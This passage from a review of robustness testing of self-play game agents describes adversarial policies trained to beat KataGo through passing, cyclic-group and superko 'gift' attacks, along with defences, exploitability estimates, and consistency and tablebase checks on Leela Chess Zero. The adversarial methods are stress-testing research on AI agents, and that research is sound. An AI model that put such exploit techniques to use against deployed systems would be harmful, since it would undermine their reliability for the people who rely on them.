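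Pleiss and colleagues designed the test for language models, not self-play agents. With a moderate amount of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average loss of about 12 on the familiar positions and 299 on the unfamiliar ones, and it still suggested illegal moves in more than 10 per cent of the unfamiliar positions.

Leela Chess Zero, run for comparison with two seconds per position, made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from about 4 to 54 across the three groups. This range doesn't measure how well a self-play agent performs outside its training distribution, because the groups are based on how common positions are in human games, not in Leela's own games.

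The groups also differ in ways that could affect any player's score. The side to move is in check in 54 per cent of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. Each side has about 24 points of material in the unfamiliar positions and 39 in the familiar ones. The random placement also often gives one side a large advantage. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that future tests use rare positions that can occur in real games and that match the common ones in material and number of legal moves. To adapt the test for a self-play agent, researchers would also need to sort the positions by how often they, or similar ones, occur in the agent's training games.

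## KataGo against opponents trained to beat it

Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions that people already expected engines to misjudge. To look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of, researchers can train a second agent, called the adversary, solely to beat a fixed agent, called the victim. The adversary can only make legal moves, so it has to steer an ordinary game into positions that the victim handles badly. The most thorough work of this kind has used KataGo as the victim.

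### Exploitability and how to estimate it

The exploitability of an agent is how much the best possible opponent could win against it, beyond what perfect play would concede. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the agent's shortfall on one side of the game:

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here π is the agent's way of playing, b(π) is the opponent that does best against it, v(π, b(π)) is the agent's average result against that opponent, and v* is the result that perfect play guarantees. Exploitability is the average of δ over both sides of the game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, perfect play earns 0.5 per game, averaged over Black and White. An agent that averages 0.1 against b(π) therefore has an exploitability of 0.4, and the maximum is 0.5.

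Match results can be far lower than what the best possible opponent would win from an agent. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a game small enough that this amount can be calculated exactly. A nearly perfect program won 0.72 units per game from the agent, but the best possible opponent would have won 2.39. The nearly perfect program won less because it plays to avoid losing, not to exploit mistakes. Similarly, someone who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock.

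Calculating exactly how much the best possible opponent would win against an agent requires following every possible line of play. This is barely feasible for one form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues therefore freeze the agent and train an opponent against it with AlphaZero's methods, but let the opponent's search use the frozen agent's policy. They call the result an approximate best response. In Leduc poker it won 2.23 units per game, close to the maximum of 2.39. In larger games, its winnings give a lower bound on what the best possible opponent would win.

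Failing to find an exploit is much weaker evidence than finding one. In chess, the method beat a version of AlphaZero from early in its training but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it failed against the later versions because their opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions may have been hard to exploit, or the opponent may never have started learning.

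Very different agents can also have the same exploitability. A strong chess program that loses to one clever sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also comparing how much training it takes to find an exploit.

In Go, an opponent trained to beat a copy of AlphaZero did so however many simulations AlphaZero used, although a longer search made the exploit slower to find. The exploit depended on how computers score the game. The trained opponent kept playing until the board was almost full, then both sides passed and AlphaZero lost. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones, meaning those it could not save, and AlphaZero would have won. AlphaZero's value network had predicted that AlphaZero was certain to win after passing. In one game, search lowered this estimate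 to 0.23, but by then it had visited the pass move so many times that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

### The passing attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They could run the network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves.

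AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way AlphaZero does. The adversary needs to predict KataGo's moves, so whenever its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it takes the move from KataGo's policy network. This ignores KataGo's search, but simulating that search in full would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

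Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an earlier version of KataGo, because a beginner that always loses to a superhuman player learns very little. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version. To check that they had found a weakness in KataGo and not just trained a better Go player, they tested whether the adversary would beat KataGo but lose to players whom KataGo beats easily.

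The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but lost to amateurs. Against KataGo, it held one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, an empty area counts only if it borders stones of a single colour, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory.

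KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules and was using them in these games, so passing was a real mistake, even though human players would treat the scattered stones as dead and give KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues easily prevented it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and they trained a new one against this patched version.

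### The cyclic attack

In Go, stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group is cyclic if its stones form a closed ring.

The second adversary usually begins by building a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to surround. KataGo encloses the group with a ring of stones, which would normally kill it. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way to escape, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

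Suppose the inner group has three liberties, the ring has eight, and the two share none. If it is KataGo's turn, it can ignore the danger for five turns and still win the race by starting on the sixth. If it waits one turn longer, it loses the ring. The capture may come many moves after this last chance, so a search can miss the connection. KataGo's value network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In the sample games without search on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins by 106 to 138 points.

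This attack does not depend on any particular scoring rule, because the adversary actually takes KataGo's stones off the board. It also works without the ban on early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each covers only 50 games, but search clearly helps overall. If the two sides played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5 at 4,096 visits, and about 0.22 at 10 million.

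The adversary's 97.3 per cent score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would make it far stronger than any human, yet it loses to amateurs. Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot describe a situation in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still modelled every opponent as KataGo. Even so, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but they are remarkable because amateurs can beat the adversary.

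Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, exploited the weakness much more reliably. He learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and played without help from a computer, winning more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, an online Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the commercial program FineArt.

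The adversary could consult KataGo's network during play, which might seem an unfair advantage. Pelrine could not, and he still won, using a general idea rather than a memorised sequence of moves. But it took an adversary with access to the network to find that idea. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

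### Three definitions of robustness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, soon began to train the program against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) proposed three definitions of a successful defence, then tested Wu's defence and two of their own.

An agent has human robustness if it does not make game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows when the agent is about to go wrong and asks a person of ordinary skill to choose a few moves in its place. The agent fails if the person could consistently and intentionally get a much better result without hindsight. This standard is demanding because the observer picks the moments most favourable to the person. KataGo fails it because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring.

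Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Researchers can only put an upper limit on this amount, because somebody may find a method that uses less compute. For a win rate of 50 per cent, the limit is at most the compute used to train the victim, since a copy of the victim would win half its games against the original.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly an agent's results against an adversary improve as it searches longer. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly KataGo's results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If KataGo needs more extra search to beat a weak adversary than to beat its own copy, search is not efficiently correcting the weakness that the adversary exploits.

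### Three defences

The table below gives the main adversaries' win rates against each defended victim. The last column compares each adversary's training compute, including the compute for any earlier adversary it was built from, with the victim's.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
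| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

#### Training from cyclic positions

From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games began from a position in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as players reported new examples. This is the same kind of remedy as starting AlphaZero's games from chess puzzles. According to Wang and colleagues, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the network of May 2023, even though that network used only 32 visits. After they trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games when the network used 4,096 visits.

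The December 2023 network had received more than three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues report that it never lost to the original adversary, but that training the adversary further raised its win rate from 0 to 92 per cent. They don't state the number of visits for the 92 per cent figure, and the win rates in the table for 4,096 and 65,536 visits are much lower. However, they estimate that 64 visits are enough to make this network superhuman, so the attack still works far above that level.

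In February 2024 Wu added positions from these new games to KataGo's training. By May, the retrained adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring, and it won 56 per cent of its games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

That last step took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100), whereas training the previous adversary had taken 1,098. The new adversary also did better against the older network at 65,536 visits, winning 35 per cent of games compared with the previous adversary's 27 per cent, although it had never trained against that network. The amount of computing used for the first successful attack can therefore make a network look harder to beat than it is.

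#### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness when they started from an early adversary that had not yet learned to make rings. KataGo needlessly adds a stone where the adversary can capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

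This attack also depends on a rule, but KataGo had trained with superko, and its input marks the moves that superko makes illegal. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo under other rules either. Wu later found that older networks also misevaluate these positions. But the adversary was highly specialised, and it won no games against the 2022 network even when that network had only four visits.

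Longer search defeats the gift attack far more easily than the cyclic attack, and the gift attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. The damage follows a small, fixed number of moves after the mistake, so a slightly deeper search of that part of the board finds it. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack against KataGo at one visit per move, but failed at 256 and 512.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

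For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play normal Go. After the nine rounds it was still clearly superhuman, though about 107 Elo points weaker than the network it started from.

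By the end of its training, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one, which it had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Every adversary attacked a ring of stones, and the attacks differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. A person who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop the others.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary without using any of the intermediate versions. It led KataGo to build a ring containing several bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. A joint is normally a reliable connection, because if the opponent plays in the gap, there is still room to connect beside it. When the adversary threatened to cut one, KataGo connected it, filling the ring's last liberty. This worked in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but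 only 4 per cent at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the 2022 network almost every time at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had helped.

The defence could not run for longer because finding attacks took so much compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as training KataGo to resist them. Some adversaries also stopped improving while they were still weak, so KataGo trained against poor opponents for several rounds.

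#### A vision transformer

KataGo and the other programs that people had beaten with rings probably all used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information from one side of the board takes many layers to reach the other. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail for large groups. A transformer can combine information from across the whole board within one layer.

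Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images, using only self-play games. It reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, without further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained version of the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer and found it the easiest of the programs to attack.

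The relative compute in the table is high because the transformer received little training. Retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer, but the adversary it was built from had already used 2,223.

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has done better on a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), this design reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent and the mean squared error on cyclic positions from 2.58 to 1.07. If the network's values run from −1 to 1, as AlphaZero's do, that error is still slightly worse than always predicting an even game, which would score 1. The test used an existing adversary, and KataGo's history suggests that one trained against the new network would win more often.

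### Why rings are so hard for these programs

The simplest explanation is that rings rarely occur in KataGo's self-play games, so the results seldom correct its mistakes about them. One of the transformer's losses to professionals shows how a gap like this can arise. It misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which the developers fixed by adding positions from the sequence to its training, but Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained the transformer.

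But a corner sequence has a limited number of variations, while a ring can take many shapes. KataGo quickly learned to defend against each attack it practised, but then lost to slightly different ones. Similarly, AlphaZero learned the Penrose positions it had practised but failed on most of a new family of them. Training on examples of the problem is therefore necessary but has not been enough so far.

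Training on more adversarial examples might still be enough to defend KataGo. Training the defender over the nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, only about 1.3 per cent of the compute used to train the original network. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's first five months of adversarial training increased the compute needed for a successful attack, and thought that much more of this training might make attacks impractical.

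The transformer result suggests that convolution does not fully explain the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer was still highly vulnerable at 13×13, where it should have coped better if the problem were that its 16 layers were too few to follow a large ring. They also built an 11×11 position containing a ring. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. Because the two positions are otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

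Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs do not represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. However, measurements inside KataGo suggest that some part of its network does respond to them. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations for two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a ring. A few activations in layer 26 differed clearly between the two positions, and training against the attack changed the same activations in a similar way. The network still evaluates the position with the ring incorrectly. It might, for example, pass information about liberties from stone to stone and count the same liberties again when the information comes back round, although nobody has shown that it does.

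The programs also seem to acquire the weakness as they improve. Both the transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable as they became stronger. A weak player may avoid the trap by accident. Tseng and colleagues point out that some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which usually wastes moves but here would remove the group inside the ring. A stronger player learns that the capture is normally unnecessary, and KataGo may have learned this rule without its exception.

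The most plausible account combines these explanations. Self-play rewards a shortcut for judging whether groups are safe because it works in nearly every game. Rings appear too rarely in self-play to correct the shortcut, and the extra training has so far corrected it only for particular kinds of ring. The mixed design suggests that network design may affect how easily the correction spreads to other kinds.

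Some readers suspected that KataGo's problem was simply the limit of its search. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, the commenter gwern suggested that the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the search to reach. Wu replied that the bamboo-joint and transformer attacks were still attacks on cyclic groups. Both points can be true, since a long delay puts the danger beyond the search's reach, and the value network's mistake about rings keeps its evaluations from showing the danger earlier.

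### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their modified version of KataGo could not run the new design without further work. KataGo's news page lists a new version of the program in April 2025 and several more networks over the following weeks. No published test of a cyclic adversary against the 2025 or 2026 networks is known, so it is unclear whether these networks are still vulnerable.

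A useful test of whether a current KataGo network is still vulnerable would be to train a new adversary against it, then report the adversary's win rate at several visit counts and the compute used in training. Testing the network against old adversaries would not be enough, because KataGo has trained on positions from the games of several of them and has usually learned to beat an adversary after practising against it.

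### Searching for bad situations

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation, and the adversary tends to exploit only one weakness. Researchers can instead search directly for situations that an agent handles badly. One group did this with KataGo by adding stones that should not have changed its move to Go positions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a similar method, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football.

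MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas by ball position. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and lets both TiZero and a reference player continue from there. Regret is the difference between their results. If the reference player scores from a situation in half of its attempts and TiZero in a tenth, the regret is 0.4 goals. When a new situation has higher regret than the one stored for its area and reference player, MADRID replaces the stored one.

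MADRID finds weaknesses across the whole pitch, including one that involves the offside rule. As with a trained adversary, the regret is only a lower bound on what TiZero loses, because a better reference player might reveal a larger gap. The situations MADRID finds may also never arise in a real match, because it does not have to reach them by playing from the kick-off. KataGo's adversaries, by contrast, had to create every ring through legal play, with KataGo choosing half of the moves.

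## Leela Chess Zero checked against solved endgames and against itself

Researchers can also test an agent without training an opponent or using human games. They can compare its moves with the correct ones in endgames that computers have solved. In other positions, they can give it the same position in two forms and check whether its evaluations agree. Much of this work has used Leela Chess Zero, which is strong and free to download.

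### An open version of AlphaZero

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started the project by adapting the Go program Leela Zero to chess. Volunteers run the self-play games on their own computers, and a central server uses the games to train the network. Leela's developers say it had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess by 2020.

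Leela's policy network is strong even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) mentions a bot that uses only this network and has reached ratings above 2,600 in fast games on Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

The project also publishes its training data under an open licence (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021). Researchers could therefore count how often a given type of position appeared in Leela's training, which outsiders cannot do for AlphaZero.

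### Mistakes in solved endgames

A tablebase gives the exact result of every position with few pieces, assuming best play by both sides. The largest free tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela's moves in three endgames with three pieces and six with four, such as king and queen against king and rook. Leela chose one move in each of the roughly 20.7 million positions where a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

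Haque (2021), a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives results for longer searches and adds a five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The table shows the share of positions in which Leela made a mistake. The early network had been updated only 60 times since starting from random play.

| Visits per move | Early network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
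|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

In the four-piece endgames, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes without search, 714 with 400 visits and 89 with 1,600. In the three-piece endgames, it made five mistakes without search and none with 400 visits.

Search could not make up for poor training. The early network made more mistakes with 1,600 visits than the strong one made without any search. (The early network was also somewhat smaller, so training may not explain the whole difference.)

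Search also helped less in the five-piece endgame, where 1,600 visits reduced the error rate about 66-fold, compared with more than 500-fold for four pieces. Haque tested a random 1 per cent of this endgame's positions. He chose the endgame partly because it is difficult, so this one example cannot show how quickly errors increase as pieces are added.

The definition of a mistake is lenient because any move that preserves a win counts as correct, even if it makes no progress. A program could score perfectly and still move its pieces back and forth until the 50-move rule produced a draw. Haque and colleagues suggest measuring how often this would happen.

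### Rare positions and failed searches

To find out which positions cause mistakes, Haque sorted them by what the thesis calls decision depth. For a winning position, this is the number of half-moves (moves by one player) to checkmate with best play. For a drawn position, it is how long the player could delay checkmate after choosing a losing move.

Without search, the network's error rates were highest at depths that occur in few positions, even when the depth was small and the position therefore fairly easy. Similarly, draws make up only about 3 per cent of the queen-against-rook endgame, and the network lost 2.0 per cent of them but threw away only 0.15 per cent of the wins.

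This suggests, but does not establish, that the network makes more errors in positions that were rare in its training. A tablebase includes every legal arrangement once, while self-play games may reach some arrangements thousands of times and others never. Rare draws might also be harder, for example because only one move holds the draw. Haque left counting the positions in Leela's training games to future work.

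With 400 visits, errors were no longer linked to rarity. All the remaining errors in the queen-against-rook endgame were at large depths, though a few in some other endgames were at small depths. Long wins did not always lead to errors. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, which takes 131 half-moves, Leela chose a winning first move both with and without search.

Some of the remaining errors came from the value network. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. Both players then promote a pawn to a queen, and White captures Black's queen after a series of checks. Moving the king to b3 instead only draws.

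The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability than the king move, 0.356 against 0.348. But the value network rated the position after the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105 for the position after the pawn move. As visits accumulate, search depends more on values than on the policy, so Leela chose the king move with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits, the search reached the decisive check, 15 half-moves ahead, where the value network finally evaluated the position as winning. From 2,700 visits, Leela chose the pawn move.

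In a more extreme five-piece example, the network alone chose a winning move, as did searches of up to 36 visits, but searches of 37 to 80,187 visits chose moves that only draw. Such cases are exceptions, since longer searches reduced the total number of mistakes in every group tested.

### The comparison with Stockfish

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) ran a similar test on both engines, using endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32 per cent of winning positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.47 and 1.67 per cent for Stockfish. Leela did better in most four-piece endgames, but Stockfish did better with three pieces and in most of the five-piece groups. Leela still made fewer mistakes on the four groups of positions they retested with 400 search steps.

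These results do not show that Leela's design is better for endgames. Stockfish's network evaluates positions but has no policy output, so testing without search leaves out more of Stockfish than of Leela. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2,850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed. Stockfish limits its rating by sometimes choosing an inferior move, so this setting may have caused some of its errors.

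Giving both engines 400 search steps favours Leela too, because Stockfish relies on examining far more positions with a faster, simpler evaluation. In another study, Stockfish 15.1, the version used here, needed about 81,000 steps to match Leela with 400. Stockfish had also been using Leela's training data since 2021, so the two engines are not independent.

The choice of network matters as well. In Sadmine and colleagues' tests, Leela made 173 mistakes in won positions with a queen against a bare king, while Haque's strong network made none in that endgame. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because Sadmine and colleagues give the version of the program but not the network.

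The same research group has also tested KataGo in Go endgames that a program can solve exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compares KataGo's moves with the solver's and includes games between the two.

### The same position in two forms

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead looked for contradictions between Leela's evaluations of related positions. They used four checks:

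- **Board transformations:** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board has no effect on the result. The researchers compared each position with its seven other orientations and recorded the largest difference.
- **Position mirroring:** White and Black exchange positions, so the player to move has the same position with the other colour.
- **Forced moves:** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.
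- **Recommended moves:** Playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change its evaluation.

Suppose Leela gives two equivalent positions winning chances of 0.8 and 0.5. The correct figure must be the same for both, so at least one estimate is wrong by at least half the difference between them, here 0.15. The check does not show which one.

Leela used 400 visits per position. For the board transformations, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side and no pawns. For each of the other checks, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Evaluations ran from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table gives the share of cases in which they differed by more than the stated amount:

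| Check | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

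The rates in the table do not rank the checks fairly, because board transformations have seven chances to produce a large difference and the positions are random arrangements that seldom resemble a real game. Mirroring probably causes few problems because programs of this kind encode the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input both times.

Board transformations could provide a useful test of behaviour outside the training distribution. Rare positions may be harder than common ones, which makes the two difficult to compare fairly. A rotated position is exactly as hard as the original, but its pieces may stand where they rarely stood in Leela's training games. If Leela's evaluations were usually less accurate in the less familiar orientation, difficulty could not be the reason. Fluri and colleagues did not measure how familiar each orientation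 was, but this should be possible with Leela's public training data.

Consistency can't show that an evaluation is correct, because a program that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four checks. Fluri and colleagues give the same warning and add that some errors may be too rare to find by random sampling.

The randomly generated positions have eight pieces, one more than the largest free tablebases cover. Repeating the check with seven or fewer would let tablebases show which of two conflicting evaluations is wrong. Haque and colleagues kept only one position from each set of symmetrical ones, so their error counts don't show whether Leela would have chosen an equally good move on a rotated board. They list testing this as future work.

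### The effect of longer searches

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of visits. Evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2 per cent of cases with one visit, 0.5 per cent with 100, 0.2 per cent with 400 and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. From 400 to 3,200 visits, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a contradiction, so each doubling of visits removed between about a third and a half of them on average.

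The researchers also used an evolutionary algorithm to search for failures. It started with 1,000 random positions and selected those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It then exchanged pieces between the selected positions, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 visits, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the positions it examined, compared with 0.05 per cent in a random search. A low failure rate on random positions can therefore understate how easy it is to find failures deliberately.

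Stockfish also failed all four checks, though its rates are not directly comparable with Leela's because the engines convert their evaluations to winning chances differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues tested it on more than 40,000 positions and found contradictions for every relation they checked. Martin and colleagues reproduced this result at the original search depth, but found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched further and that the contradictions in each position disappeared beyond a certain depth. Evaluations that agree with each other at that depth could still be wrong.

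### Harmless stones in Go

A Go position can also change in ways that should not affect the best move. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded games and added one stone, or one of each colour, inside territory that one player already controlled, where an extra stone usually makes no difference.

To check that the added stones were harmless, the researchers evaluated the positions with a strong Go agent using 800 visits. The player to move had to have nearly the same chance of winning before and after the change. When the researchers added two stones, they also checked each one separately, and each had to change the winning chances no more than a pass would.

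The extra stones might also cause the examiner to misjudge the changed position, so the researchers had it evaluate that position again after playing the move that was best in the original one. For example, suppose it first estimated the player's chance of winning at 40 per cent, but after that move estimated the opponent's chance at only 30 per cent. The second estimate implies that the player has about a 70 per cent chance, and the researchers used this higher figure.

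An attack succeeded if the tested agent chose a good move in the original position but, after the stones were added, chose one that the examiner judged much worse. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits should have captured a large white group. After two irrelevant stones were added, it saved four of its own stones instead, which was worth much less. The policy network had given the capture such a low probability that 50 visits were not enough to discover its value.

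Lan and colleagues tested an attack that adds stones to Go positions, using four public agents and six sets of games. With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against the networks alone, without search. Against KataGo with 50 visits, it succeeded on 58 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Amateur players who reviewed examples agreed that the agent's move was obviously inferior in 90 per cent of cases.

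The 58 per cent figure is the share of games for which a directed search found a failure, not the chance that a random pair of harmless stones would mislead KataGo. The attack was generally harder when the agent searched for longer. Fifty visits is a small number, though Lan and colleagues point out that some Go agents are already superhuman with that many.

The evidence from Go is also less certain than a contradiction between rotated chess boards. The rules of chess guarantee that the rotated positions are equivalent, but the Go researchers relied on another agent to decide that the stones were harmless, and that agent may share some of the tested agent's errors. The amateurs' review reduces this concern, because the mistakes had to be obvious to people.

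Like MADRID's football situations, the changed positions might never arise in a real game. So Lan and colleagues show that KataGo's judgement can depend on irrelevant details, but they don't show how often this would make it lose real games.

### Newer networks

The main Leela results come from networks trained by 2023. Fluri and colleagues used a network from a training run that began in April 2022, according to Leela Chess Zero's wiki. Since 2022, the project has moved from convolutional networks to transformers, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The change might make evaluations depend less on where the pieces stand, but no known published study has repeated the endgame tests or the four consistency checks on the newer networks.

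Pleiss and colleagues used a newer Leela network in their 2026 test on familiar and random positions. It had 15 layers and was trained partly to imitate a larger network. They judged its moves with Stockfish rather than a tablebase and did not compare equivalent positions, so their results cannot show whether these errors have become rarer.

Researchers have recently applied consistency tests to language models. Hu and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal. None of the six is a self-play chess agent, so these results do not change the findings about Leela.

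## Nim and Chomp, where perfect play can be computed

In Nim, a short calculation gives the best move in any position, so researchers can check every decision an agent makes, even on a large board. In chess, tablebases give the correct result only for positions with few pieces.

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. The players take turns to remove one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the best move, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in every column with an odd number of ones and a 0 in every other column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only the middle column has an odd number:

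| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010 |

A player who must move when the nim-sum is zero will lose against perfect play. In any other position, the player to move can win by making the nim-sum zero. Here that means changing the middle digit of one heap. In the heaps of 4 and 5 this digit is 0, so changing it would add counters, which the rules forbid. The winning move is therefore to cut the heap of 3 (011) to 1 (001). The opponent must then change one heap, which always makes the nim-sum nonzero, and the player can return it to zero. This continues until the player takes the last counter.

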